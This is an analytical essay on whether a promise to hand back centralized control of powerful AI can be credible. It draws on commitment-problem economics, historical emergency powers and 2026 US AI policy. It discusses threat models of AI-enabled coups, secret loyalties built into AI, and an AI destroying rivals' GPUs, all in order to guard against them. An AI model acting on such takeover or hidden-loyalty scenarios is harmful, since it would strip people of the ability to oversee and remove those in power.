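# Can Temporary Centralization of AI Control Be Made Credible?

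## What temporary centralization of AI means and who proposes it

Temporary centralization of AI means concentrating control over the development or use of very powerful AI in one company, government or group of governments, with the stated intention of ending the arrangement later. Its proponents have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. They worry that someone will build such a system carelessly, or use it as a weapon, before anyone knows how to prevent the damage. They think many competing developers would handle that period poorly, so they would put one body in charge until it is over and then have that body give control back.

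The *acute risk period* is the time during which someone could cause a catastrophe by building or misusing very powerful AI and no lasting protection exists. The *holder* is the person or body with the concentrated control. *Devolution* means giving that control back, and the recipients may be the public, states, firms or a new lawful authority that nobody has designed yet. The acute risk period has no fixed length, and whether lasting protection exists is a matter of judgment. The holder will probably be the best informed on this question and the least neutral.

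Under sole control, one body has the strongest AI systems and everyone else depends on its restraint. This differs from regulation, in which many developers keep their own computers and model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, which anyone with enough computers can run) and a public authority sets conditions. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is a mild form of regulation. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, it gives the federal government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system is a severe form. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it, Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, every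 charter would need reapproval after ten years, and no company could release a high-risk system until the federal government had approved it. Several companies would still build AI under her system. The distinction can blur, because a regulator that refuses every license but one creates a single project even though it owns nothing.

### Forms the idea takes

The most drastic version gives the job to a single developer. AI-safety writers call this a *pivotal act*. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) defines the term as one large, world-changing act sufficient to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The stock example, from the early AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors used to train AI, so that no rival can destroy the world six months later. Yudkowsky chose such an extreme example because he thinks an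 act weak enough to be safe would also be too weak to stop everyone else.

Defenders of this plan would let a small group stop the world from being destroyed, but not decide humanity's future. They think the rescue falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists. That group should then hand the choice of what comes afterwards to a process that leaves room for moral growth and does not lock in the values of any company, nation or generation. Defenders say humanity can take as long as it likes to design this process once nobody is able to destroy the world. They also expect the people in charge to give up control, since alignment researchers (the people who work on making AI do what its developers intend) mostly take moral humility for granted, and anyone competent enough to carry out the rescue would see why they should. This evidence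 is thin because it concerns the opinions of people who do not yet have the power, and the people giving orders at the crucial moment may be executives or officials who never shared those opinions.

A single national project, usually called a Manhattan Project for AI, is the more familiar form. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes the American version as competing with a matching Chinese project for "perpetual cosmic hegemony". Nothing in that description is temporary, and a national project counts as temporary centralization only if its founding terms include an end. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight because it was secret, and people cannot hold a project to its promise to dissolve if they don't know it exists. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Harry Truman,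 the vice president, learned of it after Roosevelt's death.

Some researchers would put several governments in charge under an interim charter. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research organization Forethought, starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that the first project to reach AGI soon has superintelligence and an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. The project's governing board would also have decided what its AI obeys, so it would in effect be a world government. The note argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for the project to belong to a coalition of democracies, with weighted votes fixed in advance so that no member can take over by increasing its population, including its digital citizens. It proposes giving countries outside the coalition major benefits and credible reassurance about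 their sovereignty. It also calls for an explicitly interim charter, on the grounds that designing a good world government is very hard and people will do it better later, with AI's help. Members would be bound to renegotiate the charter after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat agreed to do.

According to the same note, the project might give power back to others after an intelligence explosion, but "that would be the project's choice". An end date in a charter binds the project only if others can still force it to comply. Forethought relies on the member governments to check one another, so that if one turns authoritarian, the rest can oppose it. This helps against a single bad member, but much less if the members collectively come to like the arrangement.

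With emergency powers over existing firms, the government takes command of AI companies in a crisis instead of starting a new project. The US government already uses many of the tools for this on defense contractors. Bostrom lists security clearances, limits on what foreigners may see, federal employees posted inside contractors' facilities, and the Defense Production Act, under which an executive order can force companies to disclose their capabilities and put government orders ahead of other customers'. This form is the easiest to begin, so it is also the easiest to begin without a written plan for ending it. Forethought expects that if a private company gets close to AGI, its government will step in anyway, hastily and without other countries.

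### What a single project would buy

The fullest comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson that both would call rough. It weighs three possible gains, none of them clear-cut.

Competing developers have a reason to move fast and neglect safety, and merging them would end the competition between them. But teams inside one project can race each other too, and a government could restrain racing among several companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because a company that wants to look more responsible than its rivals has a reason to publish safety research and point out flaws in their systems.

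Pooling computers might also allow more time for safety work. If the pooled project goes faster, the American lead over China grows, and the United States could use that lead to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work is most valuable. This depends on China not responding, but Hadshar and Davidson think it probably would, by centralizing its own efforts, by trying harder to steal the weights, or by a move such as blockading Taiwan. A government that justified the merger as a way to beat China would also have trouble explaining why it had then decided to pause.

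A single project would have fewer systems to break into and more money to defend them, probably with the government's best protection. It would also be a very attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the model weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would put more effort into stealing them. A single project therefore looks more useful for keeping dangerous AI from weaker groups than for keeping it from China, which has both the skill and the motive to steal the weights.

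### Why many researchers would rather not

Hadshar and Davidson say it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. They only tentatively guess that it would probably be net bad, because it would concentrate power. With no rival projects, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Somebody could more easily build secret loyalties into the AI, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everyone. The public would get worse access to advanced AI because nobody would be competing to sell it to them. The single project would also be closer to the government than several projects could be, because the president would not have to divide attention among them.

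A well-designed project could offset some of this. For example, it could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and its charter could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But a company sells its best product because it would otherwise go out of business, whereas a monopoly licenses its models as a matter of policy, and policies are "easier to go back on". Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible because its maker will be able to break it, and gain by doing so, when the time comes to keep it. Even if the promise is sincere at first, power may change whoever holds it. People behave decently partly because they need one another's cooperation, and someone with that much power would need it much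 less.

Critch objects that planning a pivotal act makes the acute risk period more dangerous even before anyone has power to abuse. If a laboratory plans to burn its rivals' GPUs, the rivals will notice, fear a drastic mistake, and rush to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory must also hire people who are willing to violate property law and national borders for the greater good. Its chief executive then has to worry that one of them will leave with files on a thumb drive and act on a different idea of the greater good.

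Critch still wants the world to change course through what he calls a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out a part. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a distributed network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that shut down any hardware that appears to be running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. His criticism of the example is right, because a network that can switch off any computer on Earth concentrates power even if forty governments built it in pieces. But it does not address Critch's point about fear among rival laboratories.

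Bostrom proposes an alternative he calls open global investment. One or more ordinary corporations build AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments all over the world, including rivals of the United States, buy shares in them. In one version, a single foreign country might own up to 20 percent. He thinks that property law is sturdier than any institution created for this purpose, and that investors who stand to lose money will defend the arrangement. He also thinks it would be fairer than a nationalized American project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts global stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 and a nationalized project at about 0.96, even if all Americans shared in it equally.

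That is a small gap between two extremely unequal distributions, and it measures money better than control, since Bostrom's own illustration includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. His plan also still relies on a strong party promising restraint, though that party is now the host government rather than the project. The American government would have to commit to not seizing the company just when it had become the most valuable thing in the country. He suggests pledges in law and treaty, and data centers spread across several countries to make seizure harder.

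### The United States in late 2026

In early December 2026 the United States had several frontier AI developers, and no one held centralized control over them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that in mid-September Trump called fears about AI "all a hoax". By the end of the month he had signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, and on October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The accord endorses independent auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats. It is not legally binding, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, although Trump calls it "morally binding". Participation in testing under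 the June order is also voluntary.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force has until about February 12, 2027 to give its advice. Its role is only advisory, and it doesn't control any company's models. At its first meeting, its members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Their tone has since softened. In October they warned companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated". On November 12, Shorouk News reports, they urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that companies would report them. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New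 Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5 to coordinate investigations and prosecutions.

People outside government are openly debating nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of it. Adam Thierer takes the opposing side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. Views on government ownership do not divide neatly by party. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for giving the federal government ownership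 stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

Congress may take up the question. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) in The Epoch Times.

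Two days earlier, the companies had themselves asked for limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the racing problem when they wrote that shared standards were needed so that caution would not put a developer "at a competitive disadvantage". These requests also count somewhat against Hadshar and Davidson's guess, which assumes that governments can regulate the worst of the racing without merging developers. Two years after they made that guess, the American government had done little to regulate the racing.

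Most of these proposals would regulate many developers. But a government with the legal power to halt AI development can also decide who may continue, and a frightened government could fairly quickly move to permitting only one project. It would surely call the arrangement temporary, but what would make its promise to give control back believable?

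## Testing whether a holder would gain by keeping the power

A promise to give power back is credible if keeping it will still be the holder's best choice when the time comes. Economists and political scientists have studied this commitment problem for decades, mostly in the context of kings, ruling classes and rival states, but their models apply fairly easily to AI.

### Why elites extended the vote instead of promising reform

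In the nineteenth century the rich men who governed Britain gave the vote to people who could then tax them. Keeping control and promising to spend more on the poor would have cost them less. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote because they feared revolution and the poor would not have believed such a promise. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." When Lord John Russell tried to extend the vote further in the 1850s, the House of Commons saw no need. It passed a second reform in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

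In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some periods. In those periods, the elite taxes itself and gives the poor the money to prevent a revolution. In other periods it pays nothing, because nobody can make it pay. The poor can therefore expect the elite to keep a promise of lasting redistribution only when they can threaten revolution, whereas having the vote brings them redistribution in every period.

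Let q be the chance that the poor can threaten revolution in any given period, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, be how much they value a payment next period compared with the same payment now. The model's equations imply that the promise delivers a fraction 1 − β(1 − q) of the redistribution that the vote would deliver. If β is 0.95, the promise is worth 14.5% as much as the vote when the threat recurs in one period out of ten, and 90.5% as much when it recurs in nine out of ten. When q is low enough, the promise cannot prevent a revolution, so the elite has to give up power.

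Oddly, this means that a well-organized public is less likely to win the vote. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labor movement, and its rulers responded by creating a welfare state while keeping control. Britain and France, where socialist parties and unions were much weaker, extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed, but they think the threat of revolution was the main reason the poor won the vote.

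The public's position before a temporary centralization of AI looks like a case of very low q. Voters, companies and other countries can still refuse to cooperate, but they may never be able to threaten the holder again once it has superintelligence. The model implies that they should use their leverage now to get a share of the power, since promises of good conduct will be worth little later.

That advice assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. France gave all men the vote in 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851. The share also has to be big enough, because in the model, enfranchising some of the poor without making them a majority does not commit the elite to anything. Giving the public a few seats on the board of an AI project would have the same defect if the other members could always outvote them.

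### Why nobody can simply buy the holder out

According to the Coase theorem in economics, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever starts out with the rights. If the theorem applied to politics, everyone else could pay a holder to leave whenever the holder's continued rule harmed them more than it benefited the holder.

Daron Acemoglu explains why paying a ruler to give up power fails in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). Courts enforce contracts between citizens, but no court can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. A ruler who is paid first can take the money and stay, while one who is promised payment afterwards has to trust citizens who will by then have the power and no need to pay. A generous retirement package for the holder of an AI monopoly is therefore as unenforceable as the holder's own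 promise to give up power. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required a redistribution of political power. That supports the theory, although the participants had much less at stake than someone deciding whether to give up control of a country.

The English crown after 1688 is the standard example of a ruler that did become trustworthy. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Glorious Revolution let the crown borrow far more because Parliament now controlled taxation, judges were more independent, and Parliament's side had just shown it could replace a king. Later historians have doubted how much the new rules achieved by themselves. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing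 costs stayed high for decades and moved with wars. David Stasavage gives much of the credit to party politics, since the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the lenders, were in power. If he is right, the crown's promises held because its lenders had a share in governing, and a constitution that gave them no share might have done much less.

### How fast shifts in power break promises

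Because war harms both sides, two states can nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they sometimes fight anyway partly because neither can trust the other to respect the settlement. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings usually keep people honest because someone cheated today can retaliate tomorrow, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate, and neither could anyone whom the holder of a superintelligence had permanently disarmed.

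Trust is hardest when one side is getting stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future power, and a declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. So the declining state may attack before then.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a stream of benefits year after year, and either can go to war for all of it. War destroys a fraction d of the benefits. If the declining state waits, the rising state's chance of winning goes up by an amount Δ. The most that the rising state can credibly offer for peace is everything this year, plus whatever it could not take by force later. When both states are patient, that offer is too small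 if

$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

For example, if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the declining state attacks when the shift is larger than 25 percentage points.

In a temporary centralization, the holder is the rising side and everyone else is declining. Rivals who expect the holder to break its promises may therefore attack the project while they still can, long before any betrayal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes this argument about the run-up to one state's superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Powell's formula suggests that such a war isn't inevitable. A shift of 50 points leads to war only if the war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake, and a nuclear war would destroy far more.

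Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that the shifts his theory requires may look implausibly large, since a state that is losing ground can usually make up part of the loss by spending more on arms. This would help less against a rival whose AI was improving itself within months. Chadefaux (2011) goes further in *Bargaining over power*. In his model, shifts in power never cause war if the two sides can negotiate over the sources of power, as states do when they create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs.

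Chadefaux's result is probably the most useful one here for a designer. A holder's promise about how it will use a superintelligence is hard to believe, but an agreement that limits the computers it can buy, or leaves some of them in other countries, reduces the power it will later have to give up. However, a centralized project is supposed to be stronger than everyone else, so its founders can weaken it only so far before it can no longer do its job.

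### Who could enforce the promise

If no court has authority over the holder, enforcement has to come from people who will find it worthwhile to act when the holder cheats. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast describes a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of only one, so he can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. The two groups could overthrow him together, but resisting alone is costly and futile, so each will act only if it expects the other to act as well. The groups may also disagree about what counts as an abuse.

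Weingast's remedy is a limit that everyone has agreed on beforehand, such as one in a constitution. When the ruler crosses it, each group knows that the other has seen the same violation and is likely to resist. A promise to return control of AI needs a limit of this kind. A fixed date, such as March 1, is better than "when the danger has passed," because people will honestly disagree about whether the danger has passed but are much less likely to disagree about whether the date has arrived.

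The people around the holder might also enforce the promise. Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) considers a ruler who needs captains to fight for him. They will fight only if they trust him to reward them after he wins, so he is better off if they can meet at his court, find out when he has cheated one of them, and depose him together. This explains why an ambitious holder might willingly accept a check on its own power. But the check protects the captains, who may be happy to let the ruler rob everyone else. Senior staff at an AI project would reliably enforce a promise to the public only if they lost something themselves when the holder broke it.

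### A worked example

Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to the holder if it succeeds and costs 200 if others remove the holder, and that giving power up is worth 30. Let p be the chance of removal. On average, keeping power is worth

$$100(1-p) - 200p = 100 - 300p.$$

This is more than 30 whenever p is below 70/300, or about 23%.

With a 40% chance of removal, keeping power is worth −20, so the holder gives it up. If AI cuts the chance of removal to 10%, keeping power becomes worth 70, more than twice as much as giving it up. The same person, with the same values and under the same charter, will then break the promise.

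If the chance of removal stayed at 10%, outsiders could make the promise credible again only by raising the penalty from 200 to more than 600, or by making giving up power worth more than 70. If AI cut the chance of removal to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 6,900. Because the required penalty rises so quickly as removal becomes less likely, a designer should worry most about whether anybody will still be able to remove the holder.

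The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. People also keep promises out of conscience, habit or loyalty, and the example leaves these out unless somebody adds them to the value of giving up power. It still shows the common mistake of judging a promise by the holder's situation on the day it is made. The calculation has to use all three payoffs and the chance of removal as they stand on the last day, when the holder has the strongest AI in the world.

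### What AI does to the numbers

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. Today an illegal order has to pass through soldiers, officials and employees, any of whom might refuse it, leak it or resign. If AI systems can do these people's work and will obey whoever controls them, a very small group could seize power or keep it without persuading anyone. This is the main reason to expect AI to reduce the chance that a holder of power is removed.

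Replacing people with AI also weakens Myerson's captains, because a ruler who doesn't need them to fight has no reason to give them a court where they can plot against him. The ruler also gains more by keeping power, since he no longer has to share the proceeds. This argument depends on how far the replacement has gone. If an AI can write most of a project's code but cannot guard its buildings or repair its power supply, many people can still refuse to cooperate.

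The chance of removal also depends on whether outsiders know what is happening. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide its progress from the public for months while telling the White House about it. A president who learns of a dangerous project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who is already helping to protect it from China will see the whistleblower as a traitor. On his account, the official with the most power to stop the project ends up protecting it, and only a few dozen people are left to judge whether its AI is safe.

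Kokotajlo also gives a reason why stepping down could be worth much less than 30. The leaders may have made reckless decisions on the way to AGI. They may fear a backlash and a trial once they devolve power, so they ask their AIs how to avoid it. Many rulers have had similar fears about leaving office. Suppose the holder expects a 25% chance of a prosecution as bad as removal, which has a value of −200. Giving up power is now worth 30 − 50, or −20, and the holder keeps it whenever the chance of removal is below 40%. The holder in the example would have been nearly indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it even before AI had replaced any soldiers.

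An amnesty could help, but it faces Acemoglu's problem, because a new government might revoke it. It would also have to cover reckless decisions without encouraging more of them. These problems matter even if the holder means well. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection against bad people was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expects even good people to be tempted to abuse their power. One commenter on his essay added that developers who build an AI loyal to humanity because they are nice still have all the power themselves.

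### Whether a holder can prove its good intentions

A holder who means to give power back would like to prove it. In *The Credible Executive* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule suggest that a well-meaning American president with this problem appoint people from the other party, set up independent commissions and make decisions more visible. These steps are evidence of good intentions because they would hurt an ill-intentioned president more than a well-meaning one.

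Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether such signals would work for a United States about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI. They conclude that spending money to show sincerity would fail, and the worked example shows why. An honest holder gains 30 from being trusted with power and a dishonest one expects to gain 70, so the dishonest holder will pay any entrance fee that the honest one would.

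It is better to make the holder's losses depend on what it does later, which political scientists call tying one's hands. For example, a government can promise restraint in public so that breaking its word will damage its reputation. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign rivals if the United States benefited. Other countries could punish the United States only if they still had some leverage over it.

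A material deposit might do more. The United States could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals, though it is largely untried. They warn that if AI makes the economy grow enormously, a sum that looks huge today could be trivial by the time it matters. The escrow agent would also have to keep the assets where the holder could not seize them. AI systems might eventually bind themselves in ways that people can't, a possibility Leskelä examines cautiously in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*.

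All these signals are about the holder's present intentions, and intentions change. An election or a dismissal can put somebody else in charge, or the original leaders can come to want more once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume the worst, since no official has ever had that much power and there is no past behavior to judge by.

### Reasons for hope

Patell and Guest point out that a promise of restraint need only be credible until the balance of power changes. A holder who is thinking of cheating should also worry about that change, because rivals may catch up. If the chance of removal is 10% while the holder is far ahead, and 20% after rivals catch up if it hasn't already been removed, the total chance is 28%. At 28%, the holder in the worked example gives power back.

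A holder that sees rivals catching up is in the position of Powell's declining state, and may use its advantage to stop them while it can. The plan may even require this, since temporary centralization is meant to keep others from building dangerous AI during the acute risk period. Rivals can check the holder by catching up only if the plan lets them catch up in some area, perhaps defensive systems or the ability to inspect the project.

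The holder might also want little. Most people would find it hard to say what they would do with a second galaxy. If keeping power is therefore worth only 50, the holder keeps it only if the chance of removal is below 8%. AI could also make giving up power more attractive by making everyone rich. If giving up power were worth 90 and keeping it 100, the threshold would fall to about 3%. Patell and Guest similarly argue that the United States might do better by out-innovating its rivals than by ruling the world as a tyrant.

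This hope is reasonable for holders who want comfort, but weak for those who want status, revenge or the victory of an ideology. Status is relative, so making everyone richer doesn't satisfy people who want it. The way an AI project chooses its leaders may also favor people who like power.

Several people may have to agree before anyone can keep the power. Suppose three holders must all consent and would split the 100 equally. Each would get about 33 for keeping power, barely more than the 30 for giving it up, so each would consent only if the chance of removal were below about 1.4%. This assumes that each can block the others. If two can exclude the third, they will split the 100 between themselves.

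Forethought would have several governments share control for this reason, but its analysis implies that adding members weakens the checks outside the project while strengthening those inside it. If a single government ran the project, other countries could threaten war, or cut off essential parts for making chips, until it shared its model weights. A large coalition might contain the whole chip supply chain and leave few powerful countries outside. It would be wise to leave at least one essential supplier outside the project's control, even if that supplier is an ally.

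### Questions to ask about any promise

- What will the holder gain by keeping power on the last day, and what will it gain by giving power up?
- Who will be able to remove the holder on that day, and could AI have replaced them by then?
- Will those people recognize a breach when they see one, and will each of them expect the others to act?
- Which sources of power could the founders withhold, so that nobody has to trust the holder to return them?
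- Who guarantees the holder's safety after it steps down, and what stops them from breaking their word?
- Would the promise survive if somebody less scrupulous took over?

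## Granting emergency power under constitutional limits

How much a holder of power could gain by keeping it depends partly on the terms on which it was granted. Most countries have already written such terms for wars and disasters. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. Drafters of these provisions must decide who declares the emergency, who holds the extra power, what it covers, what it may never touch, and how it ends. The Roman Republic settled all of these questions, and its arrangement worked for about three centuries, longer than any modern emergency clause has existed.

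### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls normally governed Rome for a year at a time, and each could block the other. When the Senate wanted a single commander, it asked a consul to name a dictator, who could give orders to everyone, including the consuls. The consul named somebody else, so he could not use an emergency to promote himself. The historian Livy writes that in 310 BC the Senate wanted a consul to name Lucius Papirius Cursor, who had once tried to execute that same consul. The consul named Papirius at night and in silence, as custom required, and then refused to speak to the envoys who thanked him.

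Rome appointed each dictator for a particular task. Usually the task was to fight a war, but some dictators only held elections, and a few hammered a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple as a ritual against plague. Lucius Manlius was appointed to hammer the nail in 363 BC, but he also tried to raise an army for a war. The tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, forced him to resign, and one of them prosecuted him the next year.

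A Roman dictator was supposed to leave office when he finished his task, and after six months at the latest. In 216 BC, after much of the Senate had died in the war against Hannibal, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator to fill the empty seats. According to Livy, he named 177 new senators, immediately resigned and walked into the crowd as a private citizen.

Good character may explain some of this, but the dictator's situation probably explains more. His soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home, and he had no permanent army or police. The consuls, the Senate and the tribunes stayed in office. If he left on time, he would be a respected senator again in a few months. In terms of the previous section's example, his chance of removal was still high on his last day, and he had a good deal to gain by giving up power.

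By the first century BC this had changed, because soldiers served for years and relied on their generals to get them land. Rome had not used a dictator for 120 years when Sulla captured the city and revived the office in 82 BC. A new law appointed him to write laws and settle the state, with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Holders of unlimited power do sometimes give it up, as Sulla eventually did, but he resigned only after killing many of the people who might have punished him. Julius Caesar first used the title in 49 BC, for eleven days, to hold elections. He later took it for ten years and, early in 44 BC, for life. Senators murdered him about a month later. The title still sounded lawful to Romans, although the task, the deadline and the independent officials that had made the office safe were gone.

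Cincinnatus, the most famous Roman dictator, is also one of the least reliable examples. In Livy's account, messengers found him working on his small farm in 458 BC, and he rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Livy was writing more than four centuries later, and he admits that most of Rome's early records burned when the Gauls sacked the city. Historians generally treat the farm scene and the sixteen-day timetable as legend, though Cincinnatus himself may well have existed.

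Even Livy's version is less inspiring than the popular one. He says Cincinnatus would have resigned sooner but stayed for the trial of a man whose false testimony had ruined Cincinnatus's son, and that the tribunes were too afraid of the dictator to obstruct it. The story shows how Romans of Livy's time thought a dictator should behave, but it is weak evidence of how a dictator actually behaved.

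### Who declares the emergency and who holds the power

Most modern constitutions let the same person declare an emergency and use the emergency powers. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book that compares 351 constitutions, finds that the share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. The share that required another body to approve the declaration rose from 44% to 56% over the same period. Only about a tenth of countries leave the declaration to the legislature.

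Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 let the president take "necessary measures" whenever he judged that public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He needed the chancellor's signature, but he could appoint and dismiss the chancellor. Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 is a little stricter. It requires a grave and immediate threat to the nation or its institutions and a breakdown in the normal working of government. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, but he can ignore their advice. Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution of 1996, the government can declare an emergency only under an act of Parliament, and any competent court can rule on whether the declaration is valid.

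*State of Emergency* reports that when declaring an emergency is easy, governments do so more often over natural disasters but no more often over political turmoil. A government that fears for its own survival may be willing to meet almost any requirement for declaring one. The holder of an AI monopoly would probably be in that position if it believed that a rival was about to overtake it.

### What the power covers and what it may never touch

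Article 48 of the Weimar constitution listed seven rights that the president could suspend, including free speech, free assembly and the secrecy of letters. It had no similar list limiting the "necessary measures" he could take. The article called for a statute to fill in the details, but the Reichstag, the German parliament, never passed one. On February 28, 1933, the day after the Reichstag building burned, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending all seven rights until further notice. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

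South Africa's drafters listed the rights that no emergency can remove, among them life, dignity and freedom from torture. They also barred Parliament from excusing officials in advance for unlawful acts. The share of countries that protect some rights even in an emergency rose from 5.2% in 1979 to almost 26% in 2010. About seven in ten countries have constitutions that allow the suspension of rights, a share that has hardly changed since 1950.

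An emergency clause also has to protect the people who can end the emergency. The Reichstag could cancel any decree issued under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag voted to cancel a budget that the chancellor had imposed by decree, so President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the budget again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In 1932 Germany had about sixty emergency decrees and five ordinary laws.

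Article 16 of the French constitution keeps parliament in session and forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while he holds emergency powers. In 2017, only 15% of emergency provisions explicitly banned dissolving the legislature. An equivalent rule for an AI project would forbid the holder of emergency power to dismiss or defund anyone able to remove that holder, or to cut off their computers.

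### How the power ends

Neither Article 48 nor Article 16 sets a time limit on emergency powers. President de Gaulle invoked Article 16 on April 23, 1961, after four generals seized power in Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the emergency powers until the end of September. Since 2008, the Constitutional Council has had to give a public opinion after 60 days on whether the conditions for using Article 16 still hold. In South Africa, an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months. The first needs a majority of the members, and every later one needs 60%.

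Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a steeper version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with the September 11 attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then extend the emergency for two months by a simple majority, for another two months with 60% of the vote, for two more with 70%, and with 80% for every extension after that. In a chamber of 100, 41 opponents could end the emergency at the second extension, 31 at the third, and 21 from about the seventh month onwards. The president would have to persuade more and more opponents that the danger was real, whereas legislators often renew ordinary expiring laws out of habit.

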